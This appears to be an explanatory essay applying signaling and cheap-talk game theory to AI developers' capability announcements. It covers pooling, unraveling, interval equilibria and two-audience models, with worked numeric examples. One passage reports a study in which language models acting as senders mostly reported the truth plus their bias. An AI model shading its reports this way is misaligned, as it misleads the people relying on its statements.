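# Cheap Talk and Costly Signals in AI Capability Announcements

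## Capability announcements that rivals cannot check

A capability announcement is a public statement by an AI developer or a government about what its AI systems can do or how fast they are improving. Examples include a benchmark score, an executive's remark to reporters, and a minister's speech about a national program. Competitors have reason to care about such statements, since a lab that thinks it is a year behind will spend its money and computing power differently from one that thinks it is ahead. But they often cannot find out whether a statement is true. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has several models in which one party knows something and another must decide how far to believe what the first says about it.

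Rivals can check some announcements only in part. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, so any rival can confirm the mathematics. But rivals cannot confirm OpenAI's claim that the proof came from an unreleased internal model, still in training, that was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra".

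### Why checking is hard

The clearest example of a claim that rivals cannot check is one about an unreleased model, since nobody outside the lab can run it. Once the model is released, a rival can test it but still cannot tell how much computing power, data and human labor went into it, and the rival needs those facts to estimate how soon the next model will arrive. Other claims concern a single training run or experiment that only the developer's staff watched. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, in which the AI company Anthropic proposes some remedies, starts from the premise that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

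Rivals cannot always check or compare published figures either. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's record of pretraining loss, a month after OpenAI had released its own. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before a later stage of training, reinforcement learning, teaches it to write code or solve science problems. Kaplan remarked that labs rarely share such data, but a rival still cannot rerun the measurement. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. A rival that trusts the numbers can therefore learn how fast Anthropic's loss has fallen, but not which lab is ahead.

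Outsiders also try to infer progress from computing power, because large data centers are hard to hide, but they can misjudge that too. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing used to train Anthropic's Claude models had typically been too high, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) read the figure as bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on verifying compute.

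Even a rival with access to the model can misjudge its abilities, because test results depend on how much computing power the tester uses. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated cyberattack exercise called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model the institute tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). A tester who allowed fewer tokens would have concluded that the models lacked the skill.

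### What a lab may want and what a rival may do

Rivals' inability to check a lab's announcements matters because the lab may not want them to know the truth. A lab gains from looking stronger than it is if it wants a competitor to give up a line of research or leave the field, or if it wants to impress investors, recruit staff or win state support. It may also prefer to look weaker, because a competitor that hears of a breakthrough may try to match it.

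The competitor can keep to its existing pace, speed up or leave. Pursuit here means speeding up after a claim, and a rumor can be enough to cause it. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes began with one. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was "curious if ours could do it too". OpenAI said its solution cost millions of dollars.

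A lab therefore has to guess how a rival will respond to its announcement. A poorly funded rival might quit on hearing that the lab is far ahead, while a rich one might double its budget. Whether the lab wants to be overrated or underrated depends on which kind of rival it thinks it faces.

### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

Suppose Lab A has trained a model that it has not released. Call A "strong" if the model can carry out a month-long software project unaided, and "weak" if it cannot. A knows whether it is strong or weak, but its rival B does not.

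Lab A is the *sender*, which makes a claim, and B is the *receiver*, which hears the claim and then acts. A's *type* is what it privately knows, here whether it is strong or weak. B's *belief* is the probability it puts on each type. Suppose B initially thinks there is a one in four chance that A is strong.

A can announce that its model does month-long projects, or it can stay quiet. If both a strong and a weak A would make the announcement, the two types are *pooling*, and B's belief that A is strong stays at one in four. If only a strong A would make it, the types are *separating*, and B learns which type A is. There are also cases in between. Suppose twelve labs are in A's position, three strong and nine weak, and every strong lab makes the announcement while one weak lab in three bluffs. Six labs then make the announcement, three of them truthfully, so B should raise its belief to one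 half. This calculation applies Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

Suppose that B leaves the field if it is convinced that A is strong, that B's departure is worth 5 units to A whatever A's type, and that the announcement is free. Separation, in which only a strong lab makes the announcement, cannot last under these assumptions, because a weak lab gets nothing by staying quiet and could get 5 units by making the same announcement. Pooling can last, because if both types make the announcement, B learns nothing from it and stays in the field, and neither A nor B can do better by changing its own behavior.

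A pattern that can last in this sense is an *equilibrium*. Signaling models use the *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side does its best given its beliefs, and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. If both types always make the announcement, B never observes silence, so Bayes' rule does not determine what B would believe if A stayed silent. The theorist has to specify that belief separately. In the example, pooling remains an equilibrium if B would not take unexpected silence as a sign of strength.

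### Three families of model

What could stop a weak lab from talking like a strong one? Theorists have built three families of model around different answers.

In *cheap talk*, the message is free to send, binds no one and is impossible to check. Sobel (2007), in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, defines it in terms of payoffs, with the sender's payoff depending on its type and the receiver's action but not on the message. Lab A's free announcement is cheap talk, and it failed to inform B because strong and weak labs wanted the same response from B. Cheap talk can convey some information when different types want different responses.

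A *costly signal* is an act that B can believe because a sender without the claimed quality would lose more than it gained by doing it. Suppose that A can stage a public demonstration. A strong lab would spend 2 units on it, while a weak lab would spend 8 because its engineers would have to prepare every task by hand. Convincing B is still worth 5. The strong lab would gain 3 and the weak lab would lose 3, so only a strong lab stages the demonstration, and B can correctly tell whether A is strong. The first model of this kind was Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, in which workers use schooling to show employers an ability that employers cannot see.

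*Verifiable disclosure* covers statements that a sender can withhold but cannot fake, because they come with proof. The weak lab cannot produce that proof, whatever its budget. Sobel's slides model this by making the available messages depend on the sender's type. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a company that courts investors with an audited financial statement. OpenAI's Lean proof is a disclosure of this kind. Anthropic plans to make some of its own claims verifiable by hosting outside evaluators with access to internal systems and data, who would verify its safety practices and monitor measures such as the share of AI research that AI performs. A demonstration is close to proof if the audience picks the tasks, but at best a costly signal if the lab picks them.

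When a claim can be proved, staying silent suggests that the truth is unfavorable. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked this out for a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not misstate them, and credited essentially the same argument to the economist Sanford Grossman. To apply it to labs, suppose that a lab's progress is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, that a lab can prove its level for free, and that every lab wants the highest rating it can get. If B rated all silent labs at the average, 0.5, each lab above 0.5 would do better to show its proof. That would leave only labs below 0.5 silent, and B would have to lower its rating of silent labs to their average, 0.25. Labs between 0.25 and 0.5 would then show their proof, the average would drop to 0.125, and so on until only a lab with no progress at all had nothing to gain from proof. Economists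 call this *unraveling*. It depends on the receiver being suspicious. In Milgrom's model, the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman withholds, so the salesman does best to disclose everything relevant.

The result rests on the strong assumption that the receiver can tell when the sender is hiding something. In *Good News and Bad News*, the buyer can do this because he can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A rival that hears nothing about a training run may not know that the run took place. Proof may also be expensive or give away the method, which gives even a strong lab an innocent reason to keep quiet. Real receivers also may not be suspicious enough. In the experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders had left undisclosed.

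### A model with one lab and one rival

Two types are enough to define the terms, but progress and a rival's response both vary by degree. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) developed the standard model for such cases, and Sobel's slides give a simple version with explicit payoffs.

Lab A has made progress t, a number between 0 and 1. A knows t, while B knows only that every value in the range is equally likely. A sends a message. B then chooses a, the level of A's progress around which it plans its own spending and hiring. B would like a to equal t, and it loses the square of any error:

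B's payoff = −(a − t)²

A would like B to plan around t + b instead:

A's payoff = −(a − t − b)²

A's *bias*, b, is the distance between the response A wants and B's best response to the truth. If t is 0.6 and b is 0.1, A wants B to plan around 0.7. If B plans around the true value of 0.6 instead, B loses nothing and A loses 0.01.

A lab with a positive b gains from being overrated, for example because it hopes to discourage B, while a lab with a negative b gains from being underrated, most obviously because it fears that rivals will try to catch up. If b is −0.1, the same lab wants B to plan around 0.5.

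The sign of b also affects whether proof leads to full revelation. A lab can demonstrate that its system is at least this good, but it can hardly demonstrate that it has nothing better in reserve. Sobel finds that when a sender has a positive bias, the power to prove "at least this much" leads to full revelation through unraveling, while the power to prove "at most this much" creates no new equilibria. These results are reversed when b is negative. A lab that wants to seem weaker than it is can prove only what it would rather hide, so unraveling does not occur and B cannot infer slow progress from the lab's silence.

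A and B are in conflict over any particular t, but both do better on average when B is well informed. If B learns nothing, it plans around 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. A's average loss is then 1/12 + b², which is about 0.093 when b is 0.1. If B knew t exactly, B would lose nothing and A would lose only b², or 0.01. So a lab that did not yet know its own progress would willingly promise to report it truthfully. Once it knows t, however, it can gain by shading the report. Even then, Sobel and Crawford showed, the sender can reveal the interval in which t lies if the bias is small enough.

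The model leaves out a lot. B knows the size and sign of b, whereas a real rival may not know whether a lab is overstating or understating its progress. A knows t exactly, although the AI Security Institute's experience with test budgets suggests that a developer can underrate its own model. Progress is a single number, so A cannot be ahead in mathematics and behind in robotics. B is the only receiver, while a real announcement reaches both investors and rivals, and a lab may want investors to overrate it and rivals to underrate it. A speaks once and has no reputation to protect. B's response is smooth, with no threshold at which B quits.

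Perhaps the most questionable assumption is that A wants to exaggerate only to a limited extent. A lab at 0.1 would like to pass for 0.1 + b but would regret passing for 1. If labs wanted the highest possible rating, each would say whatever earned it, regardless of its progress, and Sobel points out that the receiver would then learn nothing from cheap talk. Whether a rival in the AI industry can learn from cheap talk therefore depends on whether too high a rating would hurt a lab, for instance by provoking competitors to speed up and overtake it or by leading it to raise money on promises it cannot keep.

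## Cheap talk: how costless claims can carry coarse information

Suppose Lab A has a small positive bias, b = 0.05. In Crawford and Sobel's model, it can credibly tell B only roughly how far it has got.

### Why B cannot rely on exact claims

Suppose B takes reports at face value, and A, a lab at 0.60, wants B to plan around 0.65. A reports 0.65. Every other lab also adds 0.05, so B plans around the wrong figure. B could subtract 0.05 from every report, but a lab that expects this will report 0.70. As Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk*, if B discounts claims by some amount c, a lab at t that wants B to plan around t + b can claim t + b + c. No discount is large enough, because A can always add it back. Exact honesty is an equilibrium only if b is zero.

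Senders do not always follow this reasoning fully. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had language models play A, told them the payoffs and asked for a message. Without further hints, the models mostly reported the truth plus their bias. A receiver who had studied enough of these messages could subtract the bias and recover the truth, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. But this pattern is not an equilibrium, because once the receiver subtracts the bias, a model would do better by exaggerating more.

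The argument against exact honesty depends on A being able to exaggerate by a small amount. In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT slides on cheap talk, Wolitzky (2024) gives an example where A cannot, because progress takes only four values: 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. If b is 3/16, a lab at 0 prefers a response of 3/16, so it does better to report 1/4, which misses by 1/16, than to report truthfully, which misses by 3/16. But if b is less than 1/8, even the smallest exaggeration overshoots the preferred response by more than honesty falls short of it, so all four types can report truthfully. If the steps between the values become small enough, they can no longer all do so.

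### How vague claims remove the small lie

When progress varies continuously, vague messages can serve the same purpose as the steps in Wolitzky's example. Suppose that B recognizes only two claims, "early" and "advanced", and expects labs below 0.5 to make the first and labs above 0.5 to make the second. B then plans around the middle of the range that matches the claim it hears, either 0.25 or 0.75. A lab at 0.20 wants B to plan around 0.25, so it says "early". But a lab at 0.48 wants B to plan around 0.53, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so it says "advanced". All the labs between 0.45 and 0.5 would do the same. B's expectation is then wrong, so the arrangement cannot last.

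If the cutoff is lowered to 0.4, B plans around 0.2 or 0.7. A lab at 0.4 wants B to plan around 0.45, which is 0.25 from either response, so it is indifferent between the two claims. Labs above 0.4 want B to plan around something higher than 0.45 and prefer "advanced", while labs below 0.4 prefer "early". No lab gains by switching claims and B reads each claim correctly, so this is an equilibrium.

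A lab at 0.35 would like B to believe it is at 0.40. It can say "we are at 0.40", but B will interpret that as one of the two claims it recognizes and plan around 0.2 or 0.7. The only exaggeration available to the lab is 0.7, which is too high, so it admits to being early.

The same reasoning works for any number of intervals. Let the cutoffs be t(0) = 0, t(1), t(2) and so on up to t(N) = 1. When B hears that A's progress lies between t(i−1) and t(i), its best response is to plan around the midpoint. A lab exactly at the cutoff t(i) must be indifferent between the claims on either side. If it strictly preferred the higher claim, labs just below the cutoff would prefer that claim too, and the cutoff would be in the wrong place. For the lab to be indifferent, its preferred response, t(i) + b, has to lie halfway between the two midpoints:

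t(i) + b = ½ × [(t(i−1) + t(i))/2 + (t(i) + t(i+1))/2]

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives the rule that links each cutoff to the two before it:

t(i+1) = 2t(i) − t(i−1) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The lab at the cutoff between them wants a response b above its true level, so B's higher response must be 2b farther from the cutoff than its lower one. B's responses are the midpoints of the intervals, so the upper interval must be longer by twice that amount.

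This growth limits how many intervals can fit between 0 and 1. If the lowest has length L, the others have lengths L + 4b, L + 8b and so on, and N of them together measure NL + 2N(N−1)b. That total must equal 1, and L must be more than zero, so the largest possible number of intervals is the largest N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

Two intervals are possible only if b is less than 1/4. At 1/4 or above, a single interval covers every possible level of progress, so A's words carry no information. The table shows how quickly the scope for communication shrinks as b rises, and includes the four positive biases that Hasani Balyani and colleagues used.

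| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Length of the top interval | B's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1.00 | 0.083 |

Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of the model sorts A's types into intervals, so a cleverer code could not tell B more. Wolitzky sets out the proof by taking any two different responses that B makes in some equilibrium. Some type of lab is indifferent between them, every higher type prefers the higher response, and every lower type prefers the lower one, so types sort into intervals. The indifferent lab's preferred response must lie between the two. B's own best response to that lab must also lie between them, because B hears the lower claim only from labs at or below that type and the higher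 claim only from labs at or above it. The lab's preferred response and B's best response are b apart, so B's two equilibrium responses are at least b apart, and only a limited number of such responses can fit between 0 and 1.

### A worked example with a bias of 0.05

When b is 0.05, at most three intervals fit, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6 is below the limit of 1 and 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2 is above it. The lowest interval has length 0.4/3, or about 0.133, and each of the others is 0.2 longer than the one below it.

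| A's claim | A's true progress | B plans around |
|---|---|---|
| "Early" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Well under way" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.30 |
| "Advanced" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

When B knows only that t lies in an interval of length ℓ, its average squared error is ℓ²/12. Since t falls in that interval with probability ℓ, the interval adds ℓ³/12 to B's expected squared error. The three intervals together add about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if B hears nothing. Measured as a typical distance from the truth (the square root of those figures), the three unverifiable phrases more than halve B's error, from 0.29 to 0.13. A also gains, since its average loss is always B's plus b² and therefore falls from about 0.086 to 0.018.

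Some labs do poorly under this arrangement. A lab at 0.95 wants B to plan around 1.00, but B plans around 0.733. The lab cannot fix this by talking, because a lab at 0.90 would also make any claim that persuaded B the speaker was at 0.95. A lab at 0.50 wants B to plan around 0.55, but B plans around 0.733 for that lab too. This is much higher than the lab wanted, but the next claim down would lead B to plan around 0.30, which is even further from 0.55.

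The top claim is the vaguest because labs are tempted to overstate their progress. B would be better informed if the three claims covered equal thirds of the scale, which would cut its expected error to 0.009. But labs between 0.283 and 0.333 would then make the middle claim, and labs between 0.617 and 0.667 the top one. Such labs stay honest only if B's response to the next claim up would overshoot what they want, which requires that claim to cover much stronger labs too. The middle claim must therefore be broader than the bottom one, and the top claim broader still. About four-fifths of B's remaining error comes from the top interval. An admission of very little progress can be precise because a lab with a positive bias doesn't want to be taken for a weaker one.

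The pattern reverses when b is negative, meaning that A wants B to underrate it. Dean (2017), in lecture slides also titled *Cheap Talk*, works through the algebra for a sender who wants a lower response than the receiver would choose, and shows that each interval is shorter than the one below. With b at −0.05, the cutoffs are 0.533 and 0.867, and B plans around 0.267, 0.70 or 0.933. The claim "we have not got very far" is now vague, since it could come from a lab with no progress at all or from one more than halfway up the scale. A claim to be near the top is precise, because no weaker lab wants to make it. B therefore needs to know whether a lab gains from being overrated or underrated to tell which of its claims are precise.

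How much a lab can tell B also depends on B's starting beliefs. The figures above apply when B thinks every level of progress is equally likely. In Wolitzky's example with four levels and a bias of 3/16, suppose that labs at 0 and 1/4 make one claim and labs at 1/2 and 3/4 make a higher one. A lab at 1/4 wants B to plan around 7/16. If B thinks the four levels are equally likely, it plans around 1/8 after the lower claim and 5/8 after the higher one. The lab at 1/4 then prefers the higher claim, so the arrangement fails. If B thinks 1/4 is much likelier than 0, and 3/4 much likelier than 1/2, it plans around something close to 1/4 or 3/4, and the lab at 1/4 prefers the lower, truthful claim. The same lab could therefore inform one rival but not another with different starting beliefs.

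### Babbling and the meaning of words

Now suppose B ignores everything A says and always plans around 0.5. A's words then have no effect, so A might as well say the same thing, or something random, whatever its progress. And if A's words have no connection with its progress, B is right to ignore them. This is a *babbling equilibrium*, and it exists in every cheap-talk game, even when A and B want exactly the same thing.

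With b at 0.05 there are three equilibria. B may distinguish three claims, with an expected squared error of 0.016, or two (with the cutoff at 0.4), with an error of 0.023, or none, with an error of 0.083. More generally, Crawford and Sobel stated that if N is the largest possible number of intervals, there is also an equilibrium with every smaller number down to one. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and gave a counterexample to them, but also supplied a correct proof, so the theorem stands. According to Wolitzky, the error concerned the step from an equilibrium with N intervals to one with N − 1. The error makes no difference in the version of the model used here, because any b small enough to allow N intervals also allows fewer.

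The choice of words adds another kind of multiplicity. Because messages are costless, a strong lab in the model could call itself "advanced" or "early" with the same effect, provided that B knows the code. Farrell and Rabin imagine a job candidate who says "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low. Dean suggests the names of football teams. A claim carries information only if strong and weak labs differ in how often they make it. If nine labs in ten describe themselves as advanced, B learns little from the word, whatever its dictionary definition.

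Farrell and Rabin think economists can take this agnosticism too far. People who share a language start with the usual meaning of what they hear, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. In Farrell and Rabin's first example, an employer has a demanding job and an easy one, and the candidate enjoys whichever job suits her ability, so she has no reason to lie. They call it absurd to suppose the employer would treat her words as noise. In their view, a listener may reasonably refuse to believe a claim because of the speaker's incentives, but not because the listener has decided that words mean nothing.

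People may not always communicate as much as their incentives allow. Farrell and Rabin describe a job candidate who knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she says which, the firm will hire her for that task. If she keeps quiet, it will hire her as a manager, for better pay, and let her choose. In one equilibrium, she reveals the answer, but only because the firm interprets anything she says, even a refusal to tell, as naming one of the tasks. In reality, she could make "no comment" understood. An AI lab can do the same, so an equilibrium in which its rival interprets every evasion as a definite report of progress deserves some suspicion.

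### Which equilibrium to expect

Economists who apply the model usually assume the equilibrium with the most intervals. They commonly justify this by noting that, before A learns its type, both sides expect to do better in that equilibrium than in the others. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, do not find this compelling, because A already knows its type when it speaks, and different types prefer different equilibria. In the example, a lab at 0.45 wants B to plan around 0.50. B does so in the babbling equilibrium, but plans around 0.30 in the equilibrium with three informative claims.

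The usual tests for choosing among equilibria in signaling games do not help with cheap talk, because they restrict what the receiver may believe after an unexpected message. When messages are free, senders can use every possible message in any equilibrium without changing the outcome, so no message has to be unexpected. The economist Joseph Farrell proposed a stricter test, which assumes that some messages are always unused and that the receiver must take them literally under certain conditions. This test is too strict, because in the uniform version of the model it rejects every equilibrium whenever there is more than one. A more recent criterion, from *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025), selects the informative equilibrium in simpler games but cannot single out the most informative one in this model.

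Chen and colleagues propose a condition they call *no incentive to separate*. Take the weakest possible lab, at 0, and ask whether it would rather prove to B that it is at 0 than accept what it gets in the equilibrium. If it would, the equilibrium fails. With b at 0.05, this lab wants B to plan around 0.05. If B knew the truth it would plan around 0, which is 0.05 too low. The lab can be compared across the three equilibria:

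| Equilibrium | B's response to the weakest lab | Distance from the 0.05 it wants | Would it rather reveal itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.50 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Two intervals | 0.20 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Three intervals | 0.067 | 0.017 | No |

Only the equilibrium with three intervals passes. The weakest lab wants to reveal itself exactly when the lowest interval is longer than 4b, and an interval that long leaves room for another below it. Chen and colleagues prove that only the equilibrium with the most intervals satisfies the condition in the uniform case and in a wider class of similar cases.

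The case for the condition is that B has little reason to doubt a lab that says it is the weakest, since a lab with a positive bias would always rather have B know its true level than mistake it for the weakest lab. The weakest lab may want to reveal its level even though it wants to be overrated, because under babbling B estimates its level at 0.5, which is much higher than it wants. If labs could prove "we are at most this far along", the weakest one would use that proof to upset any equilibrium that fails the condition. By symmetry, when b is negative, the condition applies to the strongest lab.

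Chen and colleagues also reach the same result by supposing either that a few senders are always truthful and a few receivers always believe them, or that lying carries a small penalty for the sender. As these imperfections shrink toward zero, the equilibria that remain satisfy the condition, so long as labs with more progress never make lower claims. Without that restriction, in a version with finitely many levels of progress, any of the original equilibria can survive the addition of truthful senders and believing receivers. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, likewise assume that higher types make higher claims and that receivers respond to higher claims with higher actions. They show that the same equilibrium emerges if the players repeatedly discard dominated strategies (those that some alternative always matches or beats), or if each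 side keeps adjusting to what the other has been doing.

The assumption that bigger claims indicate greater progress seems reasonable for people who share a language, and it makes the most informative equilibrium a sensible first guess. But it is an assumption about how people talk and does not follow from the payoffs. If B has come to treat all of A's announcements as noise, and A knows it, neither can restore communication by changing only its own behavior.

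### When talk cannot change anything

In some situations, such as pure conflict, there is no choice among equilibria because babbling is the only outcome. Wolitzky notes that if whatever A gains B loses, every equilibrium gives both sides the same payoffs as babbling. A statement that helped B would hurt A, so A would not make it. B can therefore learn from A only if both prefer some response to the truth over the response B would choose in ignorance. Rival labs may meet this requirement more often than the word "rival" suggests. In the example with b at 0.05, A wants to mislead B a little, but it also loses when B is badly wrong.

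Different types of A must also want different responses from B. Strong and weak labs wanted the same response, so B learned nothing from their free announcement. Talk would fail in the same way in Farrell and Rabin's first hiring example if the demanding job paid better, because the candidate would then want it whatever her ability.

The requirement is slightly weaker than it looks when the sender can talk about more than one thing. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and does not care which good the buyer chooses. Saying that both are excellent does not help the seller, but the buyer can believe a statement about which is better, and in the example this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a lab that wants a high rating in everything might credibly tell a rival that it is further ahead in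 mathematics than in robotics. This works only while the lab is indifferent between the rival's responses to its two possible statements. Wolitzky questions how robust such equilibria are, since even a slight preference for one response could determine what the sender says.

Suppose, for example, that every lab, strong or weak, strictly prefers that B abandon mathematics rather than robotics. If one statement were more likely than another to make B abandon mathematics, every lab would make it, and B would do what it would have done if they had said nothing.

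## When vague claims inform a rival in a race

Even when two labs are racing for the same prize, any of three complications can give lab B a reason to listen to lab A's cheap talk. A usually has investors to convince as well as a rival to mislead, it competes in several fields at once, and it cannot be sure that news of its lead will slow B down. Without such complications, the race would be pure conflict, and B should ignore A's cheap talk.

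### One claim, two audiences

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, studied a sender whose claim is free to make and reaches two receivers at once. Suppose investors and a rival, Lab B, both hear Lab A say whether it is strong or weak. If they believe A is strong, the investors provide funding worth 5 to A, and B pursues A. Pursuit lowers A's payoff by only 2 if A is strong, because it can probably stay ahead, but by 8 if A is weak, because B will overtake it before it can deliver what it promised.

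A strong lab that says it is strong gains 5 and loses 2, for a net gain of 3. A weak lab that made the same claim would gain 5 and lose 8, so it does better to admit that it is weak. Only the strong lab claims strength, so both audiences can believe the claim. The numbers are the same as for the public demonstration that only a strong lab would stage, but here A's loss comes from B's reaction rather than from making the claim.

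Neither audience could learn A's type in a private conversation, because a weak lab would tell investors it was strong, and a strong lab would tell B it was weak to avoid pursuit. Farrell and Gibbons call this case *mutual discipline*. Their example is a firm that wants bond raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it is not.

If the two losses are swapped, a strong lab loses 8 from pursuit and a weak lab loses 2. If listeners believed the labs' claims, a strong lab would then lose 3 by telling the truth and a weak lab would gain 3 by lying. Each would rather be mistaken for the other, so honest claims cannot be an equilibrium. The swapped numbers are plausible when a strong lab has a valuable lead that B could still close. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) assumes this ordering in a model of danger warnings. The original numbers fit a lead that B is unlikely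 to close, or a weak lab that pursuit could ruin.

Under Farrell and Gibbons' general condition, honest public claims are an equilibrium if neither type of lab would do better by lying, after adding up its gains and losses across all audiences.

| Situation | Gain from honesty with investors (strong, weak) | Gain from honesty with B (strong, weak) | Total (strong, weak) | Can listeners trust a public claim? |
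|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit hurts the weak lab more | 5, −5 | −2, 8 | 3, 3 | Yes |
| Pursuit hurts the strong lab more | 5, −5 | −8, 2 | −3, −3 | No |
| A would like to scare B off a little | 4, 4 | 3, −3 | 7, 1 | Yes |
| A would like to scare B off a lot | 4, 4 | 6, −6 | 10, −2 | No |

In the last two rows, A would be honest with investors in private, perhaps because a weak lab could not meet the terms investors set for a strong one. But A always wants B to think it is strong, so B could learn nothing from A in private. When A cares more about its investors than about B, it is honest in public because investors are listening, and B learns from its claims. When A cares more about B, a weak lab lies in public, so investors can't trust a claim they could have trusted in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this *subversion*.

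A lab may also prefer that nobody learn anything. Suppose, in the first row, that investors will fund A unless they hear that it is weak, and that B will keep its current pace unless it hears that A is strong. If A says nothing, it gets the 5 and B does not speed up. A strong lab would get only 3 from an honest claim, and a weak lab would get zero. If investors will fund A only after hearing good news, A gets nothing by staying silent, so a strong lab will speak. B can therefore expect to learn more from a lab whose investors have doubts than from one whose investors are convinced.

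The same problem arises when the audiences watch what a firm does. *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1988) models a firm choosing a financing contract, a costly signal that both investors and a competitor can see. Earlier work had concentrated on cases in which good and bad firms choose different contracts. When a competitor is also watching, all the reasonable equilibria are often pooling, meaning that good and bad firms choose the same contract and the competitor learns nothing from its terms.

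### "Better at mathematics than at coding"

A lab that cannot credibly say it is good may still be able to say credibly what it is best at, like Wolitzky's seller with two goods. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) gives conditions under which a sender can honestly rank several things it knows about, even when it could not credibly describe any one of them alone. The sender and receiver may disagree strongly about how large each response should be, but the conditions require them to agree on which should be larger.

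Suppose A's progress in mathematics and in coding are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A wants B to plan around a figure 0.3 above the truth in each field. With a bias that large, A can tell B nothing about either field alone, but it can say which is further along. If B believes this, it plans around 2/3 for the more advanced field and 1/3 for the other, which are the averages of the larger and the smaller of two such numbers.

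For example, a lab A at 0.6 in mathematics and 0.4 in coding might want B to plan around 0.9 and 0.7. If A truthfully says that it is better at mathematics, B's figures are too low by 0.23 and 0.37, and the squared misses total 0.19. If A says that it is better at coding, the misses are 0.57 and 0.03, and the squares total 0.32. Lying therefore raises the total by 0.13, which is two-thirds of the gap between A's two levels of progress. This two-thirds ratio holds for any lab and any bias that is equal in both fields. A wants to raise both of B's estimates, but a comparison can raise one only by lowering the other.

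The comparison reduces B's average squared error in each field from 0.083 to 0.056. The error falls further as A ranks more fields. It is 1/(6(n + 1)) per field when A ranks n fields, or 0.015 for ten fields. That is about as accurate as the three-claim equilibrium for a single field with a bias of 0.05, and the ranking works even for a lab with a much larger bias. Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved that a complete ranking comes close to full revelation as the number of fields grows.

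A lab can sometimes do better with a vaguer ranking. A set of slides on the paper, also titled *Comparative Cheap Talk*, gives the receiver's estimates under complete and partial rankings when the receiver acts only on an estimate above 3/5. Suppose B gives up any field where it estimates A's progress at more than 3/5. Without information, B estimates 1/2 for every field and stays in all of them. If A ranks mathematics first, coding second and robotics third, B's estimates become 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and B gives up only mathematics. If A says only that robotics is its weakest field, B estimates 5/8 for each of the other two and gives up both.

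A can still make a credible comparison if it cares more about its reputation in one field than in another. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) showed that a sender can always make some credible comparison, even if what it wants does not depend on the truth. Suppose that A wants high estimates and values an increase in mathematics twice as much as an equal increase in coding. A plain ranking would fail, because every lab with these preferences would claim to be better at mathematics. But A can use a weighted comparison, in which one statement leads B to estimate 0.61 for mathematics and 0.28 for coding, and the other leads B to estimate 0.39 and 0.72. When mathematics is counted twice, both pairs of estimates add up to 1.5, so A has no reason to lie.

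This requires B to know exactly how A weighs the two fields, and to respond by degrees. If B can only abandon a field or stay in it, there may be no way to balance the two statements. Chakraborty and Harbaugh warn that with several rivals, better information may not help those who receive it. If three labs hear that A is weak in coding and all three move into coding, each may do worse than if none of them had heard.

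### When a lead discourages a rival and when it provokes one

In the example with investors, B always responded to a strong A by speeding up. Research on patent races suggests that B's response depends on how far along B is. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Each firm chooses how much effort to make, and more effort makes a breakthrough more likely at any moment but costs more.

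The equations are simple enough to solve when the firms can see each other's progress. The table gives B's effort in that case, measured as the expected number of breakthroughs per unit of time. In these calculations, the patent is worth 1, the cost of effort is half its square, and neither firm discounts the future.

| B's progress | B's effort if A has no breakthrough | B's effort if A has one breakthrough |
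|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| One breakthrough | 0.38 | 0.67 |

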